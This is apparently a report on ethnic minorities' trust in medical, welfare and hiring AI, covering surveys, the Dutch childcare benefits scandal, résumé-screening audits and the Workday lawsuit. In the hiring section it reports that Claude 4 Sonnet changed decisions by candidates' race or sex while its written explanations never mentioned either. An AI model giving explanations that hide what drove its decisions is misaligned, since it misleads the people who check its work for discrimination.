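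Rinderknecht and colleagues note that dermatology clinics can reuse photographs taken for a patient's care to build AI without asking the patient, provided they remove identifying details. Patients who want to be asked are therefore objecting to a real practice. But if many patients refuse, the software will have fewer pictures of darker skin to learn from and may work less well on it. Patients with darker skin would then have the strongest reasons to withhold their photographs, even though they most need better data.

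This survey cannot show that minorities are warier than anyone else about sharing data, because it had no White comparison group. It also included only nine Hispanic and four Indigenous people, so its results mostly describe Black and Asian participants. Participants came from a university medical centre and a research database, which people who distrust medical research are unlikely to join, and about three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree.

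Civil rights groups also worry that Black patients will miss out on useful AI. San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026) describes a November report in which the NAACP warned that AI could widen health gaps without better broadband, training and access to care. If a hospital's best AI service requires a fast internet connection, it will help poorer patients less, even if the program is unbiased.

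### What patients want to know

The Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey gives little sign that Black and Hispanic patients are especially wary of AI in health care. White adults were the most likely to want their provider to tell them about the use of AI. The table gives percentages from Yam and colleagues and from Pew's *White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say*, which breaks the answers down by task.

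| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider should say if AI is used to make a diagnosis | 86 | 72 | 64 | 83 |
| To analyse medical scans | 85 | 78 | 65 | 84 |
| To explain lab results | 84 | 75 | 65 | 77 |
| To take notes during an appointment | 75 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| To schedule an appointment | 57 | 60 | 46 | 53 |
| I have little or no say over the use of AI in my care | 60 | 40 | 43 | 42 |

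Black adults were 22 percentage points less likely than White adults to want to be told about AI in diagnosis. They were also more likely to be undecided, but this explains only part of the gap. Among those who gave an opinion, about 78 per cent of Black adults wanted to be told, compared with 92 per cent of White adults.

White adults also felt they had the least control over the use of AI in their care. According to the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of say over whether a provider used it, compared with 23 per cent of Black adults and 27 per cent of Hispanic adults. Black and Hispanic patients seem unlikely to have more control in practice, so White adults may have a more realistic idea of how little any patient has.

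Most people in every group thought it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI, including 75 per cent of White adults and 67 per cent of Black adults in the Pew Research Center's figures. Wanting to be told does not necessarily indicate fear, since a patient may be curious or plan to ask for a second opinion. A patient who deeply distrusts the hospital, meanwhile, may see no point in being told. The survey did not ask for reasons, so the results do not rule out distrust among those who did not want to know. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that minorities have a special fear of medical AI.

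### Past abuse and present treatment

Writers on medical mistrust among Black Americans often trace it to the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, without telling them what they had or treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. If mistrust comes mainly from such abuses, better treatment today would reduce it only slowly, but hospitals could do more about it if it comes mainly from how doctors treat patients now.

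In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that news of the Tuskegee study, which the press exposed in 1972, led older Black men to use less medical care and shortened their lives by up to a year and a half. They compared Black men with other groups, and men who lived near Tuskegee with those farther away, before and after the news broke.

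More recent evidence suggests a greater role for personal experience. *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors* (Mundy, Judd and colleagues, 2025) uses questionnaires that 8,500 Black and White Americans aged 52 or older completed between 2014 and 2016. Seventeen per cent of Black participants said they had faced racial discrimination while getting medical care, compared with 2 per cent of White participants. On a trust scale from 11 to 55, Black participants scored 0.4 of a point lower than White participants of the same age, sex, education and type of area. People who reported discrimination scored more than 4 points lower than those who did not. The racial gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for discrimination.

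This result is more striking because the participants were 73 years old on average, so most were adults when the Tuskegee study became public. If memories of the study had made Black Americans distrust doctors regardless of their own treatment, a gap should have remained among those who had never faced discrimination.

The questionnaire asked about discrimination over a whole lifetime, so the study cannot fully separate the past from the present. A woman of 75 may have been describing a segregated hospital in the 1950s rather than her last appointment. Someone who grew up hearing about Tuskegee may also be more likely to suspect racism when a doctor is dismissive. In that case the history still matters, because it affects how people interpret their own experiences. The analysis also left out people with no regular source of medical care, who may distrust doctors most.

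For *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, Cueva, Marshall and colleagues (2024) asked 72 Black patients in a Seattle hospital how much they agreed with 12 statements about how doctors treat people of their ethnic group. Among the statements about suspicion, the patients agreed most that health workers do not take their group's complaints seriously, with an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement that health workers treat them like "guinea pigs" averaged 3.0, which is neutral. One patient, who suspected that race was why they did not get more pain medicine, said that staff sometimes promised to check, then left and did nothing.

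The difference between 3.4 and 3.0 is small, and some of these patients did fear experiments. But their main complaint was that doctors don't listen, which is a common experience today. A patient whose doctors have ignored her pain has good reason to ask whether AI software trained on those doctors' notes will also fail to account for it.

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, studied Black Americans' cultural mistrust, meaning distrust of institutions because of how they have treated one's group. In an online experiment, participants judged a skin cancer screening decision made by either an AI system or a human doctor. Those with little mistrust of medicine found the doctor more trustworthy and fair than the AI, while those with high mistrust rated the two about equally.

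This fits with Nong and Platt's finding that people who distrust the health system also tend to distrust its AI. These patients may have little faith in the hospital's software, but they also have little faith in its doctors, so they lose less if one replaces the other. Surveys that ask people to choose between AI and a doctor are therefore hard to interpret. In the study by Robertson and colleagues, Black respondents were less likely to choose AI for a diagnosis, which could reflect doubts about the software or relatively high confidence in their own doctor.

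### Chatbots for mental health

Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than White Americans to use AI for mental health advice. EMARKETER's *Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely to use AI* reports that 21 per cent of Black adults, 19 per cent of Hispanic adults and 12 per cent of White adults do so, citing a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026). The poll also found that the cost of health care and difficulty getting it lead many people to ask AI about their health.

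The gap may be larger among younger people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, which also covers young adults, found that Black respondents had about five times the odds of White respondents of asking a chatbot for mental health advice at least once a month. That estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 21. Racism may be one reason for seeking support online. In a survey of 1,005 Black young adults, *Online Racism, Digital Mental Health Tools, and Online Mental Health Communication* found that those exposed to more racism online also used digital mental health tools more.

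Black Americans who use chatbots for mental health support do not necessarily trust them. Word In Black, a group of Black-owned news publishers, surveyed Black Americans about AI and mental health in 2026. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, 2026) reports that they turn to chatbots because other help is hard to get, yet fear that the technology is racially biased. Someone who cannot afford a therapist, for example, may use a chatbot despite doubting it.

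Word In Black's survey probably overstates how common chatbot use is. BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health* reports that the survey found nearly 70 per cent of Black adults use ChatGPT, whereas Pew found that 49 per cent used any chatbot. The likely reason is how Word In Black recruited respondents. The St. Louis American's *AI and mental health*, which appears to advertise the same survey, invited any Black adult to take part online, and people with strong views about chatbots were more likely to accept. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can both use chatbots and doubt them than of how many people do.

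Pew's random sample supports the same conclusion. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Asian adults were the only ethnic group in which more people said "help" than "hurt" on any of the three. Black and Hispanic adults are more likely than White adults to use AI for mental health advice, but neither group leans towards thinking it helps. Neither KFF's figures nor Pew's show how much the people who use it overlap with the people who worry about it, so they may be different members of the same group.

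Young Americans of all backgrounds also use AI despite doubting it, so this pattern is not specific to ethnic minorities. Kikuchi and colleagues report that adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet 49 per cent think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people and only 23 per cent think they do more to help.

The fear of racial bias in these chatbots has some basis. MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* (2024) describes how researchers compared replies from GPT-4, then a leading model, with replies from people on online support forums. Clinical psychologists helped judge the replies without knowing which came from the model. GPT-4 was less affected by signs of a person's race than the human respondents were, but its replies were still 2 to 15 per cent less empathetic towards Black people, and 5 to 17 per cent less empathetic towards Asian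 people, than towards White people or those whose race was unknown.

A Black user would have been right to think that GPT-4 might treat her worse than it would treat a White user, and right to still prefer it to strangers on a forum. Her choice would be harder to defend if she could see a good therapist, because the researchers did not compare the model with professional care.

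## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and welfare fraud scoring

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to help decide whose childcare benefits to check, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens were more likely to be checked. Like the patients in Obermeyer's study, parents did not know about the scores they were given. If staff found even a small mistake, they could demand the whole benefit back. These demands ruined thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

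### How the model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 per cent of the bill for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The state pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so parents who have received too much end up owing it money.

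Paying first and checking later also makes fraud easier. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported in July 2020 that political choices had pushed the tax authority towards fighting fraud from 2011, and that the Bulgarian case pushed it further (*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*).

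According to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, the model scored new and changed claims for rent and childcare benefit each month. Staff examined the claims with the highest risk of error, and the tax authority withheld payment until they had done so. Between 2014 and 2019, staff examined about 79,000 people selected this way.

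The model used Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. Applicants without it received a higher risk score, but the ministry stressed that this alone could never get a claim selected. The people selected usually scored high on several indicators. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

Removing nationality would not have hidden applicants' origins from the model. The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which newcomers receive when they register in the Netherlands. According to an internal document, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the country. A woman born in Curaçao is normally a Dutch citizen, so the nationality indicator would have treated her like someone born in Utrecht. But if she moved to the Netherlands at 30, the age of her number would have shown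 that she was a newcomer.

### What happened to a selected family

Staff could ask a selected family for documents, and until late 2019 they applied the rules strictly. If a signature was missing, or the parents had not paid a small part of their own share of the bill, staff could stop the benefit and reclaim everything already paid out.

Suppose two couples each spend €15,000 a year on a nursery, and each forgets to pay €200 of its share. The poorer couple has received €14,400 in benefit and the richer couple about €5,000. If staff reclaim the whole benefit from both, the poorer couple owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

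According to Amnesty International, tax authority staff could label parents as fraudsters for even a minor error. If those parents had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and refused to let them repay in instalments. Both couples in the example would have owed more than €3,000.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke down under the strain. The authorities also took children from some affected families into care.

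### What the model did and what people did

The model selected claims for examination, and selection alone could delay a family's benefits while nursery bills were still due. Staff, not the model, decided whether anyone had committed fraud and how much they should repay. They applied a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

The tax authority's harsh rules explain most of the severity of the harm, and its model helps explain who suffered it. If the authority had kept the rules but picked claims to check at random, it might have found fewer mistakes and would still have ruined many families, but those families would have included fewer foreign citizens. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing €200, foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch parents, but they would not have lost their homes over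 a forgotten payment.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff also used applicants' nationality when they looked for organised fraud without the model, and that this too was discriminatory. Some of the unequal treatment would therefore have happened even if the model had not existed.

In its 2022 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the model's risk scores had also gone beyond the monthly checks, to a team involved in launching fraud investigations. Four months earlier, it had told parliament otherwise. According to Amnesty International, staff who reviewed claims could not see why a person had scored high. A reviewer might well read a missing receipt as fraud in a file marked high-risk and as an oversight in another, but nobody has measured how often that happened.

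Staff were also under pressure to recover money. The tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct.

### The findings and the government's resignation

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that the tax authority had violated privacy law in three ways. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which it did not need, had used nationality in its risk model, and had used nationality to search for organised fraud. The AP judged both uses of nationality discriminatory because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification.

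That ruling was based on the model's inputs and does not show how many extra checks the nationality indicator caused. The ministry's later analysis found that foreign citizens were overrepresented among those selected, but some of them would have been selected anyway because they were single or had low incomes. There is strong evidence of discrimination, but its extent is uncertain.

In late 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these violations. It issued another fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

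In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself for a system that left no room for individual circumstances. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, but he returned to office after the next election.

### How many families, and compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had asked for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The second figure may be much too high. Sources in an investigation by the newspaper NRC said that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

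The dispute is about whether the tax authority warned parents before stopping their benefit. The government had recognised many parents as victims on the assumption that they were not warned, but the authority's records show that it had written to many of them. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, and said it could not know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The government does not plan to take any money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

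Neither figure measures how many parents suffered discrimination. A victim receives the benefit that the tax authority wrongly reclaimed or withheld, plus 25 per cent of that amount for financial damage and €500 for every six months the problem lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. The formula does not take nationality into account. These figures also cannot be compared directly with the 79,000 people the model selected, because that group includes people who claimed only rent benefit and people whose claims were approved by staff.

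Compensation has been slow and expensive. It had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the government's replies in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Judges had set deadlines for the compensation agency in 17,937 cases, and it had missed nearly four out of five of them.

The government aims to finish paying parents by the end of 2027. One of the main routes for extra compensation was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026, but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

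EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of the files on children taken into care is not going ahead for now. In December, the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), about a ruling published the week before. In that ruling, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm done to an affected parent's children.

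### What people suspected beforehand

A few people suspected discrimination years before the government admitted it. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after the tax authority stopped childcare benefits for half its parents, almost all of whom were of foreign origin.

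In 2017, the first of two tip-offs to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens alleged that the tax authority kept records of second nationalities and raised the suspicion that it checked foreign citizens more often. The tax authority denied both that July and did not admit until April 2019 that its denial had been wrong or incomplete. The suspicion was accurate, and the spreadsheet and the pattern of stopped payments were good reasons to hold it.

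These suspicions were about officials and their records. Hardly anyone outside the tax authority could have feared the risk model in particular, because the authority kept the model's workings secret. Even inside the authority, managers approved the model's privacy assessment only in March 2021, eight months after the model had been shut down for good, according to a November 2021 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën.

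The agency and the nursery dealt with many families, so they were better placed than the parents to see a pattern. A mother who knows only that her own benefit was stopped may blame herself for a missing form, but a nursery manager can notice what dozens of affected parents have in common.

### Student grants and the Amsterdam experiment

Unfair checks on Dutch students came to light through a similar pattern. Students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and for about a decade the agency that pays it used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. It did not use nationality or ethnicity, but in 2023 journalists reported that almost all the students whom lawyers were defending in these cases had a migrant background.

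An outside investigation confirmed in 2024 that the agency had checked students with a migrant background more often. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning the use of a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. The government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls the checks a "discriminatory fraud detection system".

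In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the data, but the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Engineers reduced the gap by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases.

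Amsterdam then tried the adjusted model on real applications for three months in 2023. It wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and was not clearly better than the city's caseworkers. The pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old records and still treat people unequally in use, though the disadvantaged group may change. The pilot did far less damage than the childcare model because the city measured the results and abandoned it.

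Amsterdam consulted a council that represents welfare recipients while developing the model, and the council opposed the model. Some members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and correcting the model's error rates would not have resolved that objection.

### Concern about systems that people cannot see

Only 18 per cent of the British public had heard of AI being used to assess welfare eligibility, but 59 per cent told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they were concerned about it. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, at least 41 per cent of the public must have been concerned about something they first learned of from the questionnaire. The 59 per cent figure therefore shows how people react to a short description of the technology, not how many were already worried about it.

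Concern about welfare AI had been 44 per cent two years earlier. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the increase since then as the sharpest for any technology covered by both surveys. News about these systems probably explains little of the increase, because awareness of them had barely changed. Concern also rose for most of the other technologies, which suggests people had become warier of AI in general. NatCen treats such comparisons as indicative because the two surveys had different samples.

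People had reason to be concerned, although few could have known it. In December 2024, after the interviews had ended, the Guardian revealed an internal government assessment of software that looked for fraud in claims for advance benefit payments. The assessment had found unequal results by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

NatCen's summary gives separate figures for Black and Asian respondents on police facial recognition but not on welfare, so it cannot show whether the groups most at risk were more worried.

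No large published survey appears to have measured how far Dutch people of Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Caribbean descent trust the government's use of algorithms, either before or since the scandal. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research has asked members of these groups about their experiences of discrimination, but people can report discrimination by officials without having any opinion about algorithms. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether the scandal made these communities more afraid of AI or only more distrustful of the tax authority.

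If a pollster had asked Dutch parents in 2016 how worried they were about the tax authority's risk model, most would not have known what the question meant. A low figure would have looked reassuring while the model was sending thousands of families a year for checks, but it would have shown only that few parents knew about the model. They would have been just as unconcerned if it had worked well.

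The people with most at stake also worry less when fraud scoring is kept secret. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object before the city tried its model because the city had told their representatives about it, but childcare benefit claimants had no such chance. In May 2026, six years after the tax authority shut down its model, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

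## Hiring software

People who expect a recruiter to be prejudiced may prefer software to read their applications, even if they have doubts about it. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about racial bias in hiring and whether AI would reduce it. The percentages in the table come from Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* and from Capital B.

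| | Black | Hispanic | Asian (mostly English speakers) | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in hiring is a major problem | 64 | 41 | 49 | 30 |
| Would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring decisions | 62 | 61 | 54 | about 70 |
| Of those who see bias as a problem: more use of AI would improve matters | 47 | 54 | 64 | 54 |
| Of those who see bias as a problem: more use of AI would make matters worse | 20 | about 10 | about 10 | about 10 |

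Black adults who saw bias as a problem were more than twice as likely to think AI would reduce it as to think AI would make it worse, but they were still the most sceptical group. Black adults were also the most likely to call bias a major problem, so expecting prejudice from recruiters does not seem to be enough to make people welcome software. Lee and Rich's experiment on cancer screening had a similar result. Black participants who distrusted medicine rated the AI and the doctor about equally.

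The last two rows leave out people who see no racial bias in hiring. That probably removes more White respondents than Black ones, so the White figures are less representative of their group than the Black figures are.

Some people prefer software because they expect prejudice from humans. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say racial bias is a problem in the workplace* quotes a Black woman in her 60s who would apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring because, she said, employers notice her colour before studying her credentials. A Hispanic man in his 40s called AI "a mask to embed the racism and sexism that already exists". Both thought people discriminate, but they disagreed about whether software would reproduce that discrimination.

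White adults were the most reluctant to apply to an employer that uses AI. Of all reluctant respondents, 44 per cent gave the loss of human judgement or contact as their main reason. Only 5 per cent mentioned a general distrust of AI or discomfort with technology, and 3 per cent mentioned bias. Technophobia and fear of discrimination therefore explain little of this reluctance, though the reasons might differ among Black respondents.

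Later surveys give less detail by ethnicity. In a summer 2023 poll by the American Staffing Association (ASA, 2023), 49 per cent of current job seekers thought AI screening tools were more biased than human recruiters, compared with 29 per cent of workers who had no plans to change jobs. The group most likely to face the software was the most suspicious of it, but it included only 157 people, and people who are repeatedly rejected may blame the software.

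Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 3,000 Americans that oversampled people of colour. Twenty-eight per cent of all respondents thought AI had made it easier for them to get a job, and 26 per cent thought it had made it harder. The findings for people of colour concern their careers, with 38 per cent changing career or planning to do so soon because of AI, compared with 23 per cent overall. This reflects worry about which jobs will exist and is little evidence of how fairly software screens applicants.

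### How a résumé audit works

Economists have long tested human employers by sending them invented applications. They write résumés of similar quality, randomly give each one a name common among either Black or White Americans, and count how many employers call back.

Researchers audit hiring software much as they audit medical language models, by changing only the name on a résumé. They can easily repeat the test thousands of times, but the result applies only to the software they tested and the way they used it.

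*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An employer can use such a model to rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Changing the name on a résumé changes its numbers slightly, which can move it up or down the ranking.

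Wilson and Caliskan put different names on more than 550 real résumés and ran them through three models. The models favoured White-associated names 85 per cent of the time (University of Washington, 2024). In comparisons involving Black men, the models put them at a disadvantage up to 100 per cent of the time.

A "case" here is a statistical comparison between groups of résumés, and White names came out clearly ahead in 85 per cent of these comparisons. This does not mean that the software picked a White candidate over an equal Black one 85 per cent of the time. The advantage in each comparison could be small and still count.

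### Newer models and the opposite preference

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models of the kind that power chatbots. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

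Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later reliably favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and four showed no reliable difference. The other two also favoured Black names, but by margins that could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of models tested. The table compares some of these results with two experiments on human employers that Gao and colleagues used as a benchmark. A negative number means Black names did better.

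| Who decided | Advantage of White names (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) | 3.2 |
| Large American companies (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.1 |

The same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when fewer applicants get callbacks. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back only about 6.5 per cent of applicants with Black names, and applicants with White names got 50 per cent more callbacks. The large companies called back roughly a quarter of applicants, so their gap of 1.6 points meant only about 7 per cent more callbacks for applicants with White names.

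If these results carried over to real hiring, a company that replaced its recruiters with GPT-3.5 Turbo would have kept the usual disadvantage for Black applicants, while one that used GPT-5.4 mini would have removed nearly all of it. Llama 3.1 8B would have created a disadvantage of similar size for White applicants. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for either group unfair.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, when companies adjust a finished model's behaviour, partly to correct biases it learned from its data. An overcorrection would explain why the preference reversed after 2023. It would also help explain Wilson and Caliskan's results if the embedding models had less post-training. None of these audits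 tested the explanation directly.

### Why the same model can give different results

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a model can look fair in a simple test but favour one group in a more realistic one. The researchers used real résumés from IT workers and told each model not to discriminate. With simple instructions, the racial gap in interview offers was close to zero. The gap grew when they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When these details came from Meta, three leading commercial models were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to offer interviews to Black candidates than to otherwise identical White candidates.

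Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. In every model and setting with a clear bias, the bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to about 12 points.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read them to check for discrimination would have found nothing wrong.

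Taking names off the résumés does not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes a similar test with 620 résumés and nine models. Although every version listed the same languages, models worked out a candidate's ethnicity from the rest of the text about 76 per cent of the time.

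Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models themselves. They found the pattern in a model's internal calculations that differed between Black and White candidates, then set it to the same midpoint for everyone. This cut the gap to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. But it requires access to those calculations, which employers who rent a commercial model don't normally have.

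These audits differ from real hiring. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and Gao and colleagues gave the models only basic facts about each vacancy. Both studies compared only Black and White candidates, so they cannot show how the models treat Hispanic or Asian applicants. Commercial hiring software may also combine a language model with other tools, or not use one at all.

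### A record of real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the same games, and pymetrics trained a program to recognise applicants who played like them. On average, the programs recommended about 58 per cent of applicants.

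American regulators use the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the test.

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each job separately, because opposite results in different jobs can cancel out in an average. If a program recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could still be equal. About 11 per cent of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants and 5 per cent for Asian applicants, compared with less than 1 per cent for Hispanic and White applicants. The jobs that failed were popular, receiving 26 per cent of all applications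 from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people.

If the programs for those jobs had recommended applications from every group at the same rate as those from the most successful group, they would have recommended 11,513 more from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants did not give their race.

These programs received no names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one, but the results were still unequal. However, failing the four-fifths rule is weaker evidence of discrimination than an audit, because the applicants were different people and may have differed in ways that matter for the job. The researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance. If the games don't, the programs turned away thousands of minority applicants without a good reason.

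A mistake by hiring software can also affect more of a person's applications than one recruiter's prejudice. Someone rejected by one recruiter can apply elsewhere and be judged by another. Applicants to pymetrics' clients could play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers assessed them on the same results. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When the researchers analysed Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on large companies in the same way, they found no such excess.

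### Whether recruiters correct the software

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final choice, which should help if that person notices when the software is unfair. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for an interview. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and student societies indicated each man's ethnicity. Each participant did this four times, twice with recommendations that appeared to come from AI but that the researchers had designed to favour one group.

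Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they saw no recommendations or ones that favoured neither group. When the recommendations favoured one group, whether White or non-White, participants chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

The participants were not choosing colleagues, and they had only four minutes for each decision. A recruiter who will work with the person hired may take more care, although one with hundreds of applications may take less. The participants also showed no racial preference, unlike the employers in the callback experiments. They may have guessed what the study was about, since student societies named for an ethnic group made race obvious.

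### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them, with some rejections coming within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which he and the other plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race.

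Mobley alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the race claims relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and Section 1981, an older civil rights law. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports. She let Mobley continue to argue disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination.

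Workday argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. Mobley replied that the company acts as their agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, had supported Mobley at that stage. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on disparate impact.

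The age discrimination claim has gone furthest in the case. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that the age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

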